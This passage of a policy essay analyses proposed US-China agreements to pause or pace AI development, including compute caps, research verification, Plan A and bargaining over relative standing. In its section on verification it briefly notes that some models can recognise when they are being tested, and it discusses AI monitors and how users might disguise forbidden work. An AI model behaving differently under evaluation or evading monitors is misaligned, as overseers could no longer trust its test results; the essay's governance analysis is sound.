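The last column matters because the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. The draft estimates that such a cluster would need about two years to reach the cap when the agreement starts. The earlier estimate of almost five years assumed slower, more precise arithmetic. Two years into the agreement, at the rates in the table, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in about six months or less, so inspectors would have to look for even smaller clusters. With a tenfold rise, the cap would reach 10^22 FLOP,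 below which the draft requires no approval for training. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

Nobody knows how fast software progress is reducing the compute needed for a given level of AI performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain a year, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a fivefold gain from Meta's Llama models, with an interval of two to ten. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval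 of two to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

The highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year, comes from MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, often after a model that used more compute had already reached it. Some of these gains may come from distillation, so during a pause the highest rates might apply mainly to a follower catching up under the cap, which would still change the parties' relative standing.

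### Would efficiency rise without large experiments?

All these rates come from years in which developers kept running larger experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the value of the main improvements depends on scale. For models trained with about 10^16 FLOP, ten years of better algorithms may have been worth only a 20-fold gain, compared with a published estimate of 22,000-fold for the whole field. Most of the gain at large scale came from switching to the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, and from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If that is right, much of the measured progress came from applying a few discoveries to ever-larger runs, and a cap would prevent those runs. But the paper's experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so its results for large models are extrapolations.

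*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. In the model, halving compute growth halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. A complete freeze would therefore end steady growth, though the paper calls the assumption contestable.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is less reassuring. It catalogues 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute went into developing each one. About half would have been possible with eight H100 chips. The estimates come from published successes, so they omit failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale. The compute used was also more than doubling every year, and by 2028 a typical innovation might need about 1,000 H100s.

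The history of the Transformer suggests that both findings can be true. Small experiments were enough to discover it, but it took much larger runs to show how valuable it was. In Barnett's catalogue, the original experiments took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine, which a single H100 could do in about half a day.

Researchers could collect promising ideas during a pause without breaking the cap, then test them at scale as soon as the pause ended. Many of the ideas would fail, because methods that work in small experiments often don't work in large ones. But the side with the better collection would restart faster, and neither side could measure that advantage beforehand.

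Efficiency would therefore probably keep rising under a cap, but more slowly. Even a 1.5-fold rise each year would require the cap to fall by more than half in two years. Progress could also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some tests. A cap that fell on a fixed schedule could immediately be too high after a discovery like that.

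### Lower caps and tests of models

The draft would let a technical body revise the cap as methods improve. Developers would have to submit code and data for every run above 10^22 FLOP, which would help inspectors estimate current efficiency. Lowering the cap would require more developers, including universities and small companies, to reveal their methods or give up training.

Each revision of the cap could also reopen the argument about relative standing. A developer knows more about its unpublished methods than inspectors do, so it could argue for lowering the cap slowly while knowing that its efficiency was rising quickly. Negotiators who disagreed about whether efficiency was rising threefold or tenfold a year would propose caps that differed by a factor of 11 after two years.

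Inspectors could also test finished models and investigate any that score surprisingly well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that if compute and research are both restricted, an unexplained rise in capability suggests that someone has broken the rules. A normal score, however, is weak evidence of compliance. Inspectors can only test models they know about, a developer could give them an old one, and some models can recognise that they are being tested. A model that performs modestly in a short test might also do much better with more computation or further training, and nobody can yet prove an upper limit on what a model can do.

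Tests need not reveal many secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes secure hardware that would run only code both sides had approved, so neither could copy the other's model or test. Existing chips may not be secure enough for this.

A government can't prove that it has deleted a model's weights. Training normally spreads copies across many chips and saves earlier versions. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem, and notes that even tamper-proof records might not show a copy extracted through a weakness in the hardware. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few, so a hidden copy would still be useful.

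The naval powers could agree to scrap battleships in the 1920s, but if the United States offered to scrap its best AI model, China would have to assume that a copy survived. An agreement can therefore more credibly stop a leader from building new models than make it give up existing ones. The draft limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP instead of banning them, partly because developers have already publicly released the weights of many powerful models.

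### Watching research and the people who do it

Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as methods for training across scattered sites. A central body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Larger permitted training runs could use only approved techniques.

Reviewing code at declared data centres would let inspectors catch some secret research when its owners tried to use it. A project with a small hidden cluster might need a large declared data centre to train its final model, and a review of the code there could reveal an unfamiliar method. Scher suggests using AI to review the code and report only possible violations, which would protect most commercial secrets. The AI reviewer would have to be hard to deceive. These reviews would miss a project that used only hidden chips.

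If Epoch AI is right that most of the progress comes from better data, a ban on new algorithms would also miss much of it. Inspectors would have to examine training data too and decide whether a cleaner or more useful dataset counted as forbidden research.

These limits could greatly restrict scientific freedom. The draft forbids countries from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work, and Scher considers requiring researchers to submit supervised work for review before publication. American law has a precedent in nuclear weapons research, where information can be secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private company. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule is constitutional. A 1979 case over a magazine's plan to publish details of the hydrogen bomb might have led to a ruling, but the government dropped it.

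Interviews and whistleblowing require less technology. According to Scher and colleagues, the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could ask these people about their work and notice if several left their jobs at once. Rewards might encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

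An AI whistleblower may need protection from a government as well as an employer. Scher suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, and having a researcher's home country oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign inspectors. Those safeguards could conflict, since few people would accuse their own government with one of its officials in the room. Asylum also affects countries' relative standing, because an engineer who moves abroad takes valuable knowledge with them. Beijing could see an American offer of protection as recruitment. Any government could also misuse the monitoring of researchers to suppress dissent or legitimate science.

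### When AI systems do the research

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research. As one sign of this, Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged very-high-effort code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Secret research would need fewer people if AI systems did more of the work. If they could do nearly all of it, a secret project would need chips and a capable model, but very few people who might reveal it.

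Inspectors could monitor what AI systems do inside a company. Software could scan prompts, answers and tool use for forbidden research, or chips could run only approved models. The scans would have to cover the company's own researchers as well as its customers, so they could expose its most valuable plans. Users might also disguise a forbidden task as ordinary programming. Scher points out that people would probably object less to close surveillance of AI systems than to surveillance of researchers, but monitoring the systems would often mean monitoring researchers' conversations with them.

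A stricter option is to prevent AI systems from becoming good at research. Scher gives the example of limiting computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and requiring a low score on tests of AI research. Inspectors could check a declared training run fairly directly. But developers would lose much of AI's value as a programming tool, and the rule wouldn't affect capable models that already exist.

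### Why safety research looks suspicious

Safety research often uses the same methods as capability research. To find out whether a model could help build a weapon, testers may train it further and try to get the best performance from it. To remove a dangerous skill, researchers have to learn which data produces it, and someone else could use that knowledge to strengthen the skill. Safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback to make models follow people's wishes, and it also made the models much more useful as products.

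The draft agreement lets its technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, including training runs above the normal cap. Without these exceptions, a pause might delay the safety work it was meant to make time for. But a rival would see large, approved runs at the other side's leading laboratories and have to trust a reviewer's judgement about their purpose. The exceptions would probably help the United States more at first, because its developers have the most capable models to study.

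Inspectors could not rely on stated intentions alone, since a team that sincerely set out to make models safer could still discover a cheaper way to train them. They could require researchers to register their plans and report accidental discoveries, but it is hard to predict where research will lead. The same problem would apply to the matched safety research in Gan's model.

Each side also has reason to be suspicious of work it can't inspect. Barnett warns that states may refuse access to classified AI programmes, as they may to military data centres. A government with no such programme would find it hard to prove that it had none. American officials could remember that Soviet weapon design continued during the nuclear test moratorium. Chinese officials could wonder what American laboratories were learning from unreleased models.

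### Who gains when research is hard to check

If algorithmic progress depends mainly on talented researchers and requires few chips, a country with many researchers can advance despite a hardware shortage. Barnett concludes from his catalogue that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. This would help China if its laboratories had enough researchers, but it is unclear which country has more people with the right skills. Scher and colleagues counted 2,164 contributors listed on papers from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and 544 on papers from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot. Companies use different rules for listing contributors, so the four-to-one ratio is only a rough guide.

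The evidence that compute matters more is stronger for large advances. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the most important advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Epoch AI also found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so it can run many more experiments. A pause would reduce this advantage if inspectors stopped large experiments on declared chips. A secret project would then depend on how many chips its owners had hidden, and the country with more declared chips might not have more hidden ones.

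Secrecy helps a party hide a breach and keep its discoveries to itself, but openness also has advantages. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, argues that open publication helps Chinese laboratories innovate close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute, because wide use of their models leads to further improvements. A ban on publishing new methods would hurt these laboratories more than American companies that already keep their methods secret. But China's government might find it easier than the American government to hide a state programme, because the American press is freer.

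The balance could change during a pause. At first, researchers with small clusters might make useful progress, which would favour a follower with skilled people and few chips. If AI systems took over most of the research, the number of chips to run them would matter more. Epoch AI cautions, however, that even millions of automated researchers might struggle to divide and combine their work. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for checking research limits, especially once AI can do the research. Inspectors would then have to find clusters far smaller than those needed to train a frontier model.

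## Proposed terms for settling who stands where

Two proposals come close to a full set of terms for an agreement between the United States and China. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, published in November 2025. The other is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. The United States could also slow its own developers without any agreement abroad, and Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, describe what that would take. The three options treat relative standing very differently:

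| | 2025 draft | Plan A | Pacing in one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A count of every country's AI chips | The same, with nearly all chips in audited data centres | No agreed measure |
| Limit | A common ceiling on new training | A common ceiling on capability, which rises over time | A standard that companies have yet to choose |
| Leader's advantage | Existing models only | A tie with the follower | Shrinks if China keeps its pace |
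| Penalty for breach | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Destruction of compute built since the deal | None unless Congress acts |
| Exit | After reliable safety research and other conditions | Restart in 2040 | Whenever the government chooses |

### A ban at a low level

The 2025 draft sets the same rules for every country. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members.

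The limit of 10^24 FLOP is tiny by current standards. Even by the lower estimates of China's compute, all of its chips together could complete a training run of that size in about 15 minutes. Having several times as many chips as China would therefore no longer help American companies train better models, although it could still help them serve more customers.

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The lead would probably shrink slowly, because American companies would keep their existing models. If the best of these took 10^26 FLOP to train and algorithmic efficiency rose threefold a year, the rate the draft cites, a permitted run could match that model after a little over four years. The draft's limits on research are meant to lengthen that period. Until then, China would have the stronger complaint, because it would be several months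 behind with no lawful way to catch up.

The United States would lose more when the halt ended. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Another suggested condition for ending it is a globally monitored project to continue development carefully. If that project replaced national ones, the United States could not resume development with its lead intact. The two founding members might also disagree about when to restart. If the council needed both votes, either country could prolong the halt to stop the other from benefiting.

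Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions first, then other efforts to disrupt their projects. These penalties should work better on small states than on China or the United States, which could retaliate. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Small states matter too, because if both countries paused without enforcing the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up with them in a couple of years.

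Scher and colleagues accept that neither country was worried enough to sign in mid-2025. They think both would sign if their leaders believed there was even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. That is plausible, but a president who put the chance at 0.1 per cent would see a large sacrifice for little benefit. Support could also weaken after three years. A government that suspected a secret project might decide it was safer to leave the agreement and build superintelligence itself.

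Destroying the chips would reduce that danger, because a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep them so people could go on using existing AI. Their choice also makes the agreement easier to accept for the United States, which has the most chips to lose.

### Plan A's enforced tie

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls its Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". Plan A is a story in which the American government makes good decisions and other governments respond as they plausibly would. In the story, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Without the deal, someone would have built superintelligence in 2030. Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

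Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains that the two governments would take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side can audit. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would then keep training models under a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same time and rate. Everyone in the world could use the results.

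A common ceiling lets the follower catch up, and Plan A would help it do so. Under the plan, frontier training centres would have to publish their architectures and training methods, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. In the simple version of Gan's catch-up formula, if diffusion supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress, doubling the diffusion rate cuts its catch-up time by about a third.

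The two countries would therefore probably be level by 2035, and the United States would have no lead to resume in 2040. Around then, both would give AIs they were certain were aligned the final say over nuclear weapons and similar powers, while people would still run ordinary policy. No one would build superintelligence until after that. If this worked, neither country could use a new lead to attack the other, so their relative standing would matter much less. The plan depends on solving alignment by then, and Astral Codex Ten says the AIs should wait longer if they need to.

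But equal models would not make the countries equally powerful. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing by 150 per cent a year while China's grows by 100 per cent. Even if the two started at the same size, the American economy would be nine times as large as China's after ten years. Plan A therefore restricts AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor, so negotiators who had agreed on a ceiling for models would also have to negotiate over factories.

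If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the compute the other had built since signing. According to a forum summary of the Kokotajlo interview, each would hold kill switches for the other's new compute, and new data centres would be built in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. Both countries would then be left with their older chips, of which the United States has far more. But China would keep whatever it had learned from American research, so the United States would not get back everything it had conceded.

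### When would a leader accept a tie?

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the features that would attract Beijing to Plan A, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, would make Washington refuse it, and that a deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look like containment to Beijing. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR employee, also says that publishing everything would cost the United States "a huge chunk of its geopolitical lead". It predicts a more limited system of outside audits instead, which would let American companies keep more of their secrets.

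A simple calculation helps show when Friedman is right. Suppose each country cares only about its share of control over advanced AI, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. The winner of a race gets full control. Take the risks from Gan's game, 40 per cent in a race and 10 per cent under an agreement. If the leader's chance of winning the race is p, it expects 0.6p from racing. An agreement that gives it a share x is worth 0.9x, so it signs only if

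x ≥ 2p/3

The follower, by the same reasoning, signs only if

1 − x ≥ 2(1 − p)/3

| Leader's chance of winning a race | Smallest share the leader accepts | Largest share the follower concedes | Is an equal split acceptable to both? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 50% | 33% | 67% | Yes |
| 70% | 47% | 80% | Yes |
| 90% | 60% | 93% | No |

On these assumptions, a leader accepts a tie if it puts its chance of winning at 75 per cent or less. If a race carried a risk of only 20 per cent, that threshold would fall to 56 per cent. So Friedman is right about a leader that is confident of winning or thinks racing is fairly safe, but a frightened leader with a narrow lead might well accept a tie. Both countries would accept a wider range of terms if they also valued survival for its own sake.

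A defender of Plan A made a related point in reply to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, arguing that the party falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. If China were catching up, its interest in Plan A would weaken, but the American interest would grow. This is a fair answer, though it means a deal requires both governments to be worried at the same time.

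A reader of AI Futures Project's blog suggested that China could sign, run a secret project and benefit whatever happened, because the deal would slow the United States. The plan puts such a project's chance of victory below 10 per cent, but the objection doesn't depend on China winning. The objection is strongest early on, when the ceiling restrains American companies and Chinese ones are still below it.

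The estimate also depends on finding 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 of today's frontier AI chips, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten expected about a million to stay missing. Astral Codex Ten says a project with the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to become decisive. With a million chips, it would presumably need less time. *Additional research for Plan A* says that its team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

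The critical LessWrong post also objects that Plan A has "no actual decision procedures". Plan A explains how each side could see and destroy the other's compute, but says little about how they would settle a disagreement. If American auditors thought a Chinese model was slightly above the ceiling and Chinese auditors disagreed, destroying data centres would be an absurdly large response. A court or arbitrator could handle most such cases, but the two governments would have to agree on which one to use and whether to obey its rulings.

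According to Friedman, individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. They also estimate a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. At a constant rate, the risk would be about 18 per cent in the first three years, but it would probably vary, since the first years would include the search for hidden chips and the disappearance of the American lead. The pause itself would then begin between equals, the case in which Gan finds a breakout hardest to deter.

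### Threatening to throttle China

Plan A and the 2025 draft both rely mainly on governments becoming frightened of AI. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would add pressure. They argued in October that China would not agree to a pacing deal that put it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to encourage a mutual deal by threatening to throttle China. Their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests an exchange in which the United States gives up the throttling and China slows down too.

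Throttling means deliberately holding back a rival's progress. The United States could do this to China by cutting off chips, rented compute and opportunities for distillation. It could also use throttling as a penalty if China broke the agreement, but China would have no matching penalty for American cheating unless the agreement gave it one.

Throttling would probably hurt China. 80,000 Hours argues that China could not keep up without American help, and the estimates of distillation and compute discussed earlier support this. The threat also has to be believable, and the American record is mixed. In April 2025 Trump banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and imposed tariffs of more than 100 per cent. China restricted exports of minerals and magnets that American factories needed. Three months later, Trump allowed the sales again, according to The Japan Times (2025).

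China was responding to tariffs as well as the chip ban, so the episode does not show how it would have responded to a ban alone. But it gave Beijing reason to expect that retaliation might work. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of trade disruption was still shaping American controls that December. The restrictions of November 2026 are some evidence to the contrary, because the Shenzhen summit still went ahead.

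Beijing would also need to believe that the United States would lift its chip controls if China signed. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China (*Walling Off China*, 2025) that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation". He saw them as protecting advantages that the United States should never surrender. If Chinese leaders thought future administrations would agree with him, they would have little reason to slow down in return for a promise to lift the controls.

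Pressure can also change what the United States wants. In the calculation above, raising the American chance of winning from 70 to 90 per cent makes China willing to concede more, but the United States no longer accepts an equal split. Washington might then ask for the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib think China will reject. This problem is smaller if the United States makes a specific offer before it starts throttling than if it throttles first and waits to see how far ahead it gets.

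Writers disagree about whether threats would get China to negotiate or intensify the race. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that China is much more likely to cooperate if the United States is comfortably ahead, because the Communist Party seeks power. Fist and colleagues also want a longer lead, partly for leverage. Brundage and Werner would instead reassure Beijing that the United States does not intend to destabilise it. They think export controls pushed Chinese researchers to use chips more efficiently and only postponed very powerful Chinese AI.

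China's pursuit of self-reliance began long before American controls, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out, so throttling would more likely speed up that policy than create it. I expect throttling would entrench the race most if Beijing thought the controls would stay whatever it did. A limited threat, tied to a deal that China could accept without remaining second, has a better chance of working, but nobody has tested one.

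China might sign such a deal and regret it three years later, once it could make more of its own chips. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 and expects it to remain at least a close second. By 2029 China might fear throttling less and think it had more to lose from pacing. It would then need another reason to stay in the agreement, such as evidence that both countries' models were dangerous.

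### How far one country can slow down alone

Pacing within one country avoids the difficulty of getting China to sign. Leicht and Singer say American companies would first have to agree on what counts as pacing. It could mean limits on models' capabilities, on computing power, or on how companies divide their resources between new models and existing customers. Outside evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed could check compliance. The government would then have to remove legal barriers to coordination and make the standard binding.

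The choice of measure would affect how the companies rank. A cap on compute would favour a company with more efficient methods, while a limit on the share of compute spent on research would still favour the company with the most chips. A capability limit avoids both problems but requires a good measure of capability. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, although he prefers pacing to a pause.

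As the leader, the United States can start or stop such a policy whenever it likes, and it does not have to show Chinese inspectors anything. But it risks spending its lead. Suppose the lead is seven months and Chinese progress does not change. Over three years, the United States could reduce its pace by

7 ÷ 36 ≈ 19 per cent

before China drew level. Halving its pace would use up the lead in 14 months. If Chinese developers slowed by half as much as American ones, as they might with less to copy, the United States could reduce its pace by 39 per cent over the same three years. One country can therefore probably afford a mild slowdown for several years, or a pause of a few months. A long pause would need either a much larger lead or Chinese cooperation.

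Leicht thought in September that Trump was not interested and that Congress was unlikely to act in time. Even a larger lead might not persuade either of them. Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against any limit. It might help to write down in advance how large a lead would be enough, although a government that later felt threatened could still raise the figure.

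China does not need to sign anything and could use the time to catch up. Singer doubts that its rejection of pacing is permanent. He thinks it probably reflects geopolitical tensions and may change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. That could happen within three years, especially if those models become as capable as the ones that have alarmed American developers. But a country that was catching up without conceding anything would also have a reason to delay an agreement.

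### Paying the follower

Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 partly because the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. An agreement that left China behind in AI could offer it concessions such as chips, a share of AI's benefits and a promise of equality later.

Chips are the most obvious thing the United States could offer China in a deal, but Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, apparently without getting anything from China in return, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Sullivan called the decision "nuts". Chinese firms, following guidance from Beijing, had still not completed the approved purchases by the time Trump visited in May 2026, according to Reuters reporting cited in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal': security expert*. American conditions on security and military use were also an obstacle. Beijing may therefore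 value chip sales less than Washington supposes, although it could value a large, reliable supply more than a small one that Washington might withdraw.

Chips could also make an agreement harder to keep. At the rate derived earlier from IFP's figures, doubling China's compute during a race would shorten the United States' lead by about three months, before counting distillation. Under a pause in training, the same chips would not immediately improve China's models, but they would help China advance faster if it cheated. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

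Renting out compute would be safer for the United States but worth less to China, because the United States could end the arrangement if China broke the agreement. Friedman recommends reversible concessions, including conditional relief from export controls. Delivering chips in instalments after successful inspections would be a middle course, since neither side would have to trust the other with the whole exchange at once.

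Sharing the benefits of AI need not speed up a breakout as much. The 2025 draft mentions security and access to AI infrastructure as possible incentives for countries that join. Plan A would offer other countries data centres, access to AI and part of the wealth it creates. China could be offered the same things, but it would have to trust American models enough to use them.

That trust was declining in 2026. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of alleged surveillance, while Washington moved towards restricting Chinese models. Chinese open models reportedly accounted for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Lifting such restrictions could therefore benefit both countries and would be a useful first exchange,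 but access to today's models would hardly compensate China for staying behind for decades.

Staged equality more directly addresses the objection about permanent second place. The parties could agree to close a seven-month gap over three years. For example, the agreement could allow China 18 months' worth of normal progress in that time and the United States 11. Both would slow down, and the American lead would shrink by a little over two months a year. The United States could stop the process if inspectors found cheating.

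Beijing is more likely to accept this than a freeze, and it might frighten Washington less than an immediate tie. Its weakness is that each side's leverage changes over time. At first China has to trust the United States to allow the later stages, but near the end the United States has given up most of its lead and has less to withhold. A three-year schedule starting in late 2026 would also span an American presidential election, and a new president might stop halfway. Friedman wants withdrawal periods and legislation that can survive a change of leadership, which would reduce this risk but not remove it.

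He would begin with narrow duties and limited inspections, and the 2025 draft also describes a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building. But the draft warns that during a delay chips will spread and governments may build secret facilities. Going slowly makes an agreement easier to sign but could leave inspectors with more hidden chips to find.

### Fairness and facts

Better evidence could help with some of these disputes but not others:

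| Dispute | Mainly about | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Is China catching up? | Facts | Comparable secret tests repeated over time |
| How many chips could either side hide? | Facts | A trial count of declared chips |
| Would throttling make China negotiate? | Facts | Its response to the November 2026 restrictions |
| How dangerous is a race? | Facts | Safety research, though experts may still disagree |
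| Should the leader keep its lead? | Fairness | A bargain or compensation |
| Who may end a pause? | Fairness | A voting rule that both can accept |

Some disputes involve both facts and fairness. *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out that before the two countries could stop improper distillation, they would have to agree on which activities count and how to gather evidence of them. Counting suspicious messages is a factual task, but whether a follower may learn from a leader's public product is partly a question of fairness.

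In the bargaining example, facts about the race determine which splits both countries would accept. If both think the leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning, any split that gives the leader between 47 and 80 per cent is better for both than racing. Measuring chips or models cannot show which split in that range is fair.

Disagreement about the facts can remove the range of splits both sides would accept. Suppose the leader thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, while the follower gives itself 60 per cent. The leader wants at least 60 per cent of control and the follower will concede at most 60 per cent, so only one split is possible. If either becomes slightly more confident, no split is acceptable to both, even though both would prefer many agreements to a race if they shared an estimate.
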